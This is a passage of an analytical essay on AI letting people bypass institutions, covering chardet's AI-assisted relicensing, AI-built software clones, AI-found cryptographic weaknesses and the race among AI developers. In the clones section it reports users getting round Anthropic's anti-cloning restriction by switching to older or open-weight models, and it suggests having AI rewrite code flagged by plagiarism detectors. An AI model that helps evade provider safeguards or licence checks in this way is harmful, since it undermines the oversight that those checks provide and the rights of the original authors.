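The market has also become more concentrated. Thousands of people and firms owned medallions, whereas two companies now dominate app-based rides in the United States. In early 2024, Uber had about 76% of the market and Lyft the other 24%, according to card-spending data. In New York, their rivals Juno and Via closed their services in 2019 and 2021.

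So one entrenched order did replace another, but Hammond's account misses some differences. The public commission he describes as losing control to private platforms now decides how many cars those platforms can use and what they must pay. The new order may also not last as long as the old one did, because it faces a kind of competition that medallion owners in 1950 did not. By 2025 the data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo's driverless taxis had overtaken Lyft in the part of San Francisco they served.

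### A licence that nobody could change

Chardet is software that guesses which encoding a text file uses, meaning which numbers stand for which letters. Programmers download it more than 130 million times a month, mostly because other Python programs depend on it. Mark Pilgrim wrote the first version in 2006, adapting code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and released it under a copyleft licence.

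Copyleft builds on copyright, which gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy and adapt it. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, lets anyone do both and requires little more than a copyright notice. A copyleft licence adds the condition that anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same licence. The condition also applies to later modifications of that version until the copyright expires, which for an individual American author is seventy years after death. Chardet's licence, the LGPL, is a milder form that lets any program use the library but keeps changes to the library itself under the LGPL.

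This was inconvenient for Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012. In 2015 Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, considered adding chardet to the standard library of approved modules that comes with the language, but the LGPL ruled that out. To change the licence, Blanchard would have needed the consent of every copyright holder, including Pilgrim, who had deleted his online accounts in 2011 and disappeared from public view. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard's complaint from 2021 that "we don't really have a way to relicense it". Easier bargaining would hardly have helped, since Pilgrim could not be found.

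### The five-day rewrite

If none of the old code remained, the old licence would not apply. In February 2026 Blanchard had Claude write a new chardet from scratch, and he later published an account with the full transcripts. His requirements included the same name, the same commands for other programs to use and no LGPL code. Claude worked under his direction in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the old program. The work took five days. Blanchard thinks writing it alone, around a full-time job, would have taken months at best. Version 7.0.0, released in early March under the MIT licence, was about 41 times as fast as its predecessor and more accurate.

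Programmers have long used a stricter version of this method, called the clean room. In 1982 the computer maker Compaq had one team study the start-up code of IBM's personal computer and write a specification. A second team, which had never seen IBM's code, then wrote a replacement from the specification. Blanchard admits that his process only approximated this. He knew the old program intimately, and Claude had evidently learned it in training, because it could describe much of the design from memory, though with mistakes. Subagents, which Claude starts to handle parts of a task, also read all 567 lines of one old file. By then the part of the new program that detects encodings was finished, and Blanchard had written 510 of those lines himself.

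His main evidence comes from comparing the finished programs. JPlag, a tool that universities use to catch plagiarism, ignores variable names and layout, so it can detect disguised copying. Its average score measures shared code as a proportion of both programs, and its maximum score measures it as a proportion of the smaller one.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
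| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The average similarity between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was only 3.3%, even though the detection code had not changed, because Blanchard had added a great deal of other material. Averages alone would therefore be misleading, and the maximum of 1.3% for the new version is stronger evidence. JPlag found three matches between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, all of them either false alarms or routine code found in many Python programs.

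Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also get a low similarity score, though most people would still consider it a derived work. Blanchard answers that he changed the design as well as the wording. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each with its own running score, while the new one passes the text through twelve steps in sequence. He adds that encoding detectors from Google and for Firefox use similar techniques, although their developers worked independently.

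### Pilgrim's objection and the law

Two days after the release, Pilgrim reappeared to complain that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He argued that the LGPL covers any modified version, that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to his code, and that "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the statement in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. He leaned towards accepting the rewrite but found both sides credible.

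Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current version of the LGPL, agreed with Blanchard on the law. He saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, since nobody had identified any protected material carried over from the old one, though he said he personally would not have chosen the MIT licence. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, calls Fontana's analysis of the copyright question probably right. Copyright protects how a programmer expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or what the program does. An American court would set aside standard phrases and anything the task dictates, then look for substantial similarity in what remains. Under that test, having seen the old code makes copying easier to suspect but isn't infringement by itself.

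No court seems to have ruled on a case like chardet by late 2026. The nearest decision came in September, when a federal appeals court ruled against programmers who had sued Microsoft and OpenAI for training AI on their code. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, explains that they had accused the companies of illegally stripping their names and copyright notices from code that the AI later produced. The law firm Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove* says the court held that the AI tool creates new code, not stripped copies. This helps people in Blanchard's position, but the court was interpreting a narrow provision about notices, and a claim that a particular rewrite copies a particular program would be a different case.

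There is also some doubt about who owns AI-written code. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) sets out the general principle that only a natural person can be an author, with the UK and Ireland as exceptions. A program can't be put under copyleft if nobody owns its copyright. Blanchard avoided this problem by switching to 0BSD, a licence that imposes no conditions. A programmer who did the reverse, using AI to replace a permissively licensed program with a copyleft one, might be unable to enforce the new licence.

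Blanchard relied only partly on bypass. His version reached users automatically because he controlled the name "chardet". He concedes that a new name would have avoided most of the argument, but many projects would never have switched to the renamed package. He therefore escaped the old licence while keeping the position he had gained under it, which an outsider with equally good code could not have done. He also still needs Python's approval to get into the standard library. Meeker notes that neither MIT nor 0BSD is on the Python Software Foundation's published list of acceptable licences, though she doubts this would be an obstacle.

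AI has made it cheaper to rewrite software to escape its licence. A company that would pay $10,000 to be free of a licence will comply if a rewrite costs $60,000, but not if it costs $2,500. Meeker doubts that the savings are usually so large, because somebody has to maintain the new version and persuade people to trust it. She thinks copyleft is dying, but slowly and from causes that predate AI. If AI also made maintenance cheaper, that would weaken her objection about cost, though probably not the one about trust.

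### Clones of games and office software

Seven months later, programmers were doing this to commercial software. Companies normally sell programs as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Decompilation turns that code back into something like the original source code. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), volunteers used to spend years decompiling a moderately sized game. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a website where they tracked their progress, announced that it would close because AI had made the work so easy. Its administrator complained that people were taking half-finished projects, completing them with AI and contributing little in return. The community was a small institution with customs about credit and cooperation, and AI ended it although nobody had intended that.

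That month Brandon Thomas, a software developer, announced free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. He had built them with Claude Opus 5.5, then only a few weeks old. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) reports that Thomas describes them as clean-room versions, based on public specifications and on watching how Adobe's programs behave. It is unclear how much of the code Claude wrote, or whether the process was as clean as he says. Thomas has since added programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening*, a blog post critical of copyright, quotes Thomas calling the Adobe replacements "super early alpha" and acknowledges that they only partially reproduce the originals.

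Such clones matter because they lower switching costs, which keep many people with products they would otherwise leave. Imagine a designer who pays $700 a year for a program and could use a free rival, but would lose $3,000 in time and damaged files by changing. She would save only $2,100 over three years, so she stays. A clone that opens her old files and puts every menu in the same place might cut the cost of changing to $500, and then she leaves. The seller could still keep her by charging less than about $167 a year, but the subscription would then earn the company much less.

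The designer would also have to work around any features the clone lacks. If that took $800 worth of her time each year, she would keep paying for the original. Early versions probably win over hobbyists long before professionals, and it isn't yet clear how many paying customers Adobe or Microsoft has lost.

The companies that supply AI can hinder its use. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that it had added two sentences to the instructions for Claude Code, its programming tool, to steer Opus 5.5 away from recreating other people's games. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reprints the statement, which cites the company's ban on using Claude to infringe intellectual property. The rule also affected people with a legitimate purpose. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a developer who makes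 digital versions of board wargames for clients who own them, and says Claude Code began refusing the work.

But users had ways round the restriction. According to Walled Culture, a programmer whose reverse engineering stopped working told Tom's Hardware that he could continue after switching to an older Claude model. The blog predicts that others will turn to open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, so no provider can add a restriction to their instructions. Those models are some months behind the best closed ones, so using them would delay a clone but not prevent it.

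### What bypass requires

In each of these cases, people could build a substitute that did the same job and test it before relying on it, and nobody who objected was both able and willing to forbid it. The table applies these three conditions to some larger institutions.

| Institution | Possible substitute | How people could test it | Who could forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi medallions | Cars booked by app | One short ride | The city or state |
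| Chardet's LGPL licence | A rewritten library | Sample files with known answers | A court, if someone sued |
| Adobe's subscriptions | A clone that opens the same files | Opening old files and comparing | Courts, and partly AI providers |
| National borders | A private town with its own entry rules | Hard to test without the state's consent | The states on both sides |
| Criminal courts | None that binds an unwilling defendant | None | The state |
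| Armies | A private force | Fighting | The government it would displace |

A replacement is easiest to test when it is software. In the strictest kind of decompilation, a program can compile the new source code and check that every byte matches the original. An AI agent can run that check thousands of times and correct its mistakes as it goes. Armies have no comparable test, so a government that replaced its soldiers with a cheaper force would learn whether that force could defend the country only when somebody attacked.

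Private arbitration shows how far people can bypass the courts. Two firms can agree to take a dispute to an AI arbitrator and get a decision in an afternoon. But if the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a public court to seize the money, so the arbitrator's authority still depends on the court it was supposed to replace. Both sides also have to agree to arbitration, which rules it out for cases such as burglary.

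Many shipowners have done something similar by registering their ships in Panama or Liberia to escape the taxes and labour laws of the countries where they live. This works because other countries accept those flags, though they still inspect the ships in port and detain unsafe ones. If a private town issued its own passports, other countries would likewise have to accept them before residents could use them to travel.

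States tolerate private armies only up to a point. Russia allowed the Wagner Group to fight abroad for years, although Russian law bans mercenaries. In June 2023 Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent his men towards Moscow. He died in a plane crash two months later, and the government took over much of his organisation.

Hammond accepts part of this. He describes defence and basic legal institutions as close to pure public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay, and he argues that a patchwork of independent private jurisdictions would soon merge or be conquered. He also notes that China's leaders tightened their control of the internet after watching protesters use it in the Arab Spring. His theory therefore suggests that bypass will weaken schools, inspections and licensing well before it affects defence and basic legal institutions. AI could change this by making small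 forces as effective as large ones. Until then, a state could stop most bypasses it cared enough about. When it let one continue, it would usually be because too many voters liked the alternative, as with Uber in New York.

### Finding copies with AI

AI may also help the people who want to enforce licences. Asahi Linux, a project that lets Apple's recent Macs run Linux, used to release most of its own code under the MIT licence. In November 2026 it announced a move to the GPL, a strict copyleft licence, after noticing that people were using AI to launder its code, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026). Its developers evidently think copyleft is still worth having, even if AI makes it easier to evade.

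Decompilation could be particularly useful to them. A company that hides copyleft code in a commercial product has usually been fairly safe, because few volunteers had the time to take the product apart. An AI agent could search thousands of products for known copyleft routines and draft a letter to each offender. The agent would need to be very accurate. If 1,000 of a million programs contained stolen code, and the agent caught 95% of them but wrongly accused 1% of the rest, it would make 950 correct accusations and almost 10,000 false ones. A second, more careful check of the accused programs would remove most of the errors, and AI would make that check less work too.

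This would make literal copying riskier, but it would do much less to stop a real rewrite. Blanchard defended himself with plagiarism detectors, and better ones might have strengthened his case. A programmer could also run the detector while working and have the AI rewrite any passage it flagged as too similar.

Patents are harder to get around than copyright because they cover how an invention works, and someone who infringes one by accident is still liable. They cost far more than copyright, which is free and automatic, and they expire after about twenty years. It is also too late to patent most of the software that people are now cloning, since an inventor generally has to apply before the product goes on sale or soon after. But a company with a new program could patent its most valuable features before release, and then use AI to look for rival programs that work the same way, whether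 a person or an AI wrote them.

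## Internet encryption in 2026

Dan Blanchard could replace chardet's code without getting its users to agree. Replacing an encryption method is harder, because two devices can exchange secrets only if both use the same method. In late 2026, researchers testing unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. Governments and companies then began to speed up a replacement they had planned to carry out over many years.

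### Why encryption standards last

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that strangers can tap, and the bank must prove its identity with a digital signature. Public-key cryptography does both, using mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, which dates from the 1970s, relies on factoring. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer family, gives similar security with much shorter keys.

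A better encryption method does little for the first firm to adopt it. Software can usually support several methods and pick the best one that both ends know, so the firm can still connect to everyone, but it gains protection only on connections to others who have also switched. Economists call this a network effect. Suppose switching costs each firm 10, and the old method exposes each firm to an expected loss of 12. If all the firms switched, each would be 2 better off. But a firm that decides alone gains 12 multiplied by the share of its partners who have switched, so it waits until that share passes 83%. If only 30% have switched, the remaining firms keep the old method.

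Old methods linger because firms that have switched must keep supporting them for partners who haven't. In 2005 a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a standard way of computing short fingerprints of files. A replacement already existed, but the main browsers accepted website certificates based on SHA-1 until about 2017, and the US government has given itself until the end of 2030 to stop using it. In 1998 campaigners built a machine that cracked a key for the cipher DES in 56 hours, but a strengthened version, which applied DES three times, remained an approved way to encrypt government data until the end of 2023. In both cases, the government's deadline was about 25 years after the attack.

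Some encryption migrations never finish. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes one in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). In 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and advises on protecting American ones, urged people to move from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography. Ten years later it told those who had not yet moved to save their money and wait for something better.

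### The timetable before December

The NSA started to worry about quantum computers. A large enough one could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, though nobody has built one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, ran an open process to find replacements and published the first of them in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

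In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to these post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, reported that the most valuable and sensitive systems had to adopt them for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) noted that national security systems also faced a deadline on 1 January 2027.

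These dates matter even though the threat does not yet exist, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when they have the means. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and its migration takes eight. The last records it sends by the old method must stay secret until year 18, so an attack before then will expose records that should still be secret. Finishing the migration in one year would shorten that period to 11 years, but it would not protect messages already recorded.

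### The lattice results of 30 November

Claude had already shown some skill at codebreaking that summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, but affected no system in use.

The November results concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA themselves. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to some other point is very hard when the grid is described awkwardly. The two NIST standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the calculations efficient but might help an attacker.

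On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal research version of Claude. One gives a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain structured-lattice problems, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. Anthropic had shown the work to members of a new panel of cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their findings, published the same day as the papers in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), were that the attack needs far more computation than known attacks, which were already impractical. The panel estimated that it would take well over 2 to the power of 1,000 operations, even against the weakest versions of the standards, as reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

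Cryptographers normally answer a better attack by lengthening keys to make the underlying problem bigger, and the new algorithm could weaken that defence. If the attacker's work doubles with every added dimension, going from 1,024 dimensions to 2,048 multiplies it by 2 to the power of 1,024. The new algorithm runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly. Under a simple formula of that kind, n raised to the power of log₂ n, the same increase multiplies the work by only about two million. The real algorithm has a different formula and requires an enormous amount of computation to begin with. But if someone finds a version that needs far less computation, longer keys will provide less protection than designers had assumed. The panel expected improvements and still advised everyone to continue the migration.

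### The withheld findings

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to adopt the new standards "as soon as possible", according to a news report collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

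On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's reported results. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition, starting with critical systems. The same day, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery about algorithms in use, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms.

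On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The companies too named no algorithms. They said they were moving the migration of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027", and that their critical systems would finish sooner.

| | Lattice results | Withheld findings |
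|---|---|---|
| Made public by | Anthropic, 30 November | US agencies, 2 December, then Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December |
| Subject | The structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Unnamed methods in current use |
| Quantum computer needed | Yes, and an impossibly powerful one | Not disclosed |
| Attack published | Yes | No |
| Unaffected, according to the announcements | Ordinary-computer security of mainstream lattice systems | NIST's post-quantum standards |

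Outsiders have tried to work out the missing names from the NSA's advice. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the web uses, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Bellovin guessed that AI had made no progress on factoring, because the NSA had suggested RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits as a stopgap. But Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one widely used 256-bit curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use when an attack is impractical.

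### Sooner than planned

This is good evidence for one part of the acceleration argument. In the network-effect example, suppose a discovery raises the expected loss from the old method from 12 to 50. A firm now gains by switching once 20% of its partners have switched, and since 30% already have, all the others follow. This happens without any negotiation or any fall in the cost of switching. The public call by governments and eight large companies may also have helped, because each firm could then expect its partners to switch.

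Organisations could put off replacing digital signatures until quantum computers were close, because a forger has to fake a signature while people still trust the method, whereas a spy can decrypt an old message years later. An attack that ran on ordinary computers would remove that reason to wait, since a forger might soon be able to impersonate a bank or sign a malicious software update. Valsorda moved post-quantum signatures from "a later thing to a now thing".

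So far, though, the acceleration is mostly promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have set a target for 2027, and Google and Mozilla have said they will move faster. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST has promised a more aggressive timetable for retiring the old methods but had not published it by 7 December. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse warned organisations not to treat it as optional.

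The largest completed change came before the December warnings. ML-KEM already protected about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, and Whitehouse gave a similar figure for post-quantum protection of British internet traffic. Most users did nothing themselves, because a few companies updated the browsers and servers. The Cloudflare figure covers only key agreement. Measuring traffic also makes progress look faster than counting devices would, because one popular website carries more traffic than thousands of factory controllers that nobody has updated for years.

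In July the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already moving to new encryption methods (quoted in Willison 2026). If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been no finished standard to move to, because NIST did not produce one until 2024. AI has therefore hastened the end of methods that governments had already decided to retire, but it has not been shown to shorten the years of public testing that a replacement needs.

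The security researcher Christopher Soghoian warns that a rushed migration can take important systems down. He fears something like the upgrades before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. After a few such failures, managers would have a reason to slow down again.

### Who may look for weaknesses

The NSA responded to the discoveries by trying to control who makes further ones. At the agency's request, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their AI cryptography research, according to a Reuters report published in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a right to see significant findings first. It was unclear whether these would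 become formal requirements.

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This resembles the lower-bound argument on a small scale. A government that wanted to stop thousands of mathematicians from studying a subject would have to watch or persuade them all. If the mathematicians come to depend on a few companies' models, the government would need only those companies to cooperate, and they could apply the same restriction to every user.

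But the secrecy protects the NSA's position as the body that knows first and decides what others may hear, rather than the old encryption methods, which the agency wants people to abandon. The discoveries may even have strengthened that position. Soghoian complains that cryptographers who know the details have had to promise silence, which leaves everyone else dependent on hints from an agency that many in the field distrust.

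The controls probably would not last. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and failed, partly because people abroad could write the same software. Soghoian expects foreign AI companies to do the forbidden research this time. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If the gap is the same in cryptography, the pause has already used up most of the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

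### One replacement for everyone

The network effects that kept the old methods in place will also entrench the new ones. The NSA's latest rules for national security systems allow only one general-purpose method for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, and it may be in use for decades.

A central body's choice can also serve interests that its users don't share. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a NIST standard for generating random numbers, and NIST withdrew its support for that method. The process that produced ML-KEM was far more open, and cryptographers around the world spent years trying to break the candidates.

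Even an honestly chosen method creates a shared risk if everyone uses it. If it has a 5% chance of failing within twenty years, there is a 5% chance that everyone loses protection at once. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each method has an independent 5% risk, the chance of losing protection falls to 0.25%. Pairing ML-KEM with another structured-lattice method would help much less, because one discovery might break both. Browsers usually pair ML-KEM with an older method, often an elliptic curve called X25519, but that is one of the curves Valsorda thinks AI may have weakened. The backup may therefore be weaker than its designers intended, although ML-KEM would still protect the connection.

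The panel also asked NIST to standardise more methods with different designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already done some of this. In 2024 it approved a signature method that doesn't use lattices, and in 2025 it chose a method based on error-correcting codes as a backup for ML-KEM.

Both the panel and Britain's NCSC advise building systems so that one algorithm can quickly replace another. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) explains that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to. If engineers follow this advice, each algorithm will be used for less time, but the arrangement in which NIST chooses algorithms and browsers adopt them may last longer, because algorithms can be replaced without changing it.

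### When the old arrangement has defenders

Replacing weak encryption is expensive, but almost everyone who uses it would be glad to do so if others did the same. The main exceptions are those who benefit from reading other people's messages, including intelligence agencies, and they can't openly campaign to keep encryption weak.

Even a change of this kind may need an authority to impose it. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbours drove on the right. No driver could safely switch alone, and in a 1955 referendum 83% voted against switching. Parliament later ordered the change anyway, and the whole country changed sides early one Sunday morning.

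Bitcoin has no such authority, and its price fell sharply after the December announcements. Its signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, but it isn't clear whether the findings affect that curve. Replacing the signatures would require broad agreement among the people who run the network, who took about twenty months to adopt a disputed upgrade proposed in 2015. The change would also leave some people worse off, because those who have lost their keys cannot move their coins to safer addresses. If the network leaves those coins alone, thieves may eventually take them, but freezing them would break the promise that nobody can interfere with another person's money. Even if a discovery persuades every owner that the old signatures are unsafe, they may still disagree about what to do with those coins.

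The ruling family with an import monopoly, from the earlier example, would be even harder to persuade. Suppose AI proved that the monopoly costs the public 200 a year, not 90. The public would want reform more, but the family would still make 50 a year from the monopoly and would still doubt any promise of compensation. A discovery would change the family's mind only if it made the monopoly less valuable to them, for example by revealing a smuggling route that customs officers couldn't close.

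Discoveries may help more against institutions that survive because each opponent expects the others to stay quiet. If AI revealed that most officials privately despised a ruler, they might all desert together, as firms abandon a weak cipher once they expect their partners to. But an official who spoke first might go to prison, whereas companies could announce their migration plans without fear. The ruler could also ask the AI companies to keep the finding secret, as the NSA did.

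## The race among AI developers

The acceleration argument relies heavily on competition, which pushes firms and governments to copy whatever works better for their rivals. This pressure lasts only while rivals are close enough to threaten one another. A competitor that pulled far enough ahead could keep any arrangement it liked. AI developers are a useful early test of the argument, since they compete hard and anyone can compare their models.

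### Who has led since 2022

OpenAI started the commercial race by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

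The table shows some of the main changes. The last two rows are based on *The Epoch Brief*, which reported the tie in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and Anthropic's new record in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). OpenAI had drawn level again by 26 November, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

| Date | Model in first place | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
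| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |

The seven-week figure makes the race look less stable than it is, because a model often loses first place to a newer one from the same company. OpenAI held or shared the lead for seven months in 2025, from o3 in April until Google overtook it in November. The lead has also kept passing among the same three companies, although Elon Musk's xAI came close to taking it in July 2025. And the scores are not always precise enough to show which model is ahead. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, but Epoch's range of uncertainty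 for each was more than ten points wide.

Commercial success followed a different course. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI seemed unbeatable until autumn 2025, when Google became the front-runner. By spring 2026, it reports, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from businesses, although OpenAI was narrowly ahead on Epoch's index all that spring. 凤凰网's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, attributes this to OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI's leaders had expected growth to come mainly from ChatGPT subscriptions and had spread their efforts across video, devices and chips, while the smaller Anthropic concentrated on a tool for programmers.

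### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly others catch up with the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier models show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025.

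The followers' lag looks smallest on the day they release a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. It will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model.

The gap also depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model on cybersecurity tests in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests probably better indicate how it will perform on unfamiliar work.

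The lead in AI has changed often among companies but not between countries. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

All of these comparisons use released models, but companies also have stronger models they have not released. The cryptographic weaknesses described in the previous section were found with unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Globaia, the independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models. If a leader uses each model privately for 60 days before release and a follower for ten, a 93-day gap between their released models corresponds to a real gap of 143 days.

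### How a short lead could become decisive

How far a lead in time puts a developer ahead in capability depends on how fast all developers are improving. If capability doubles every T months, a developer who is L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times its rival's capability. A three-month lead therefore means about 1.2 times the capability if doubling takes a year, and 8 times if it takes a month. The table also includes a measured rate, METR's estimate, as reported by Globaia, that the length of task AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 129 days since 2023.

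| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Three months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Seven months | 1.5 | 3.1 | 128 |

With steady doubling, a developer with a three-month lead stays ahead by the same factor however long the race lasts. MacAskill's argument in the Forethought essay depends on the doublings speeding up, which he expects once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on, and a rival follows the same path three months later. After three months the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.2. The factor is 2 after 21 months and about 11 after 23 months and three weeks, even though the rival has not slowed down. Real growth would hit some limit before the doublings became instantaneous, but by then the leader might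 have used its advantage.

MacAskill infers that one country or coalition will probably become far more powerful than all the others, and that it will then act to protect its position. The AI-enforced constitution described earlier would be one way to do this.

AI progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. It estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with six points a year for models without that ability. A three-month lead is therefore worth about 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 at the slower rate.

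Part of the argument depends on much faster progress than has been measured so far. In his Cold Takes post on lock-in, Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months in AI that automates science could become a technological lead of several centuries. That requires about a century of research every month, or 1,200 times the normal pace. In its study of Anthropic, METR estimated that progress there was roughly double the normal pace, and only for well-specified tasks. At double speed, a three-month lead is worth six months of ordinary research.

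A factor of 8 is also hard to interpret, because capability has no natural unit. An agent that can finish tasks eight times as long might be worth eight times as much to a software company, but it would not make an army eight times as strong.

### What could stop the leader

Diffusion is the best-documented obstacle. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that in October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and below only Claude Opus 5.5. A leader could slow diffusion by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose revenue it needs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and it has to sell something to pay for that. It could, though, sell its second-best model and use the best one for research.

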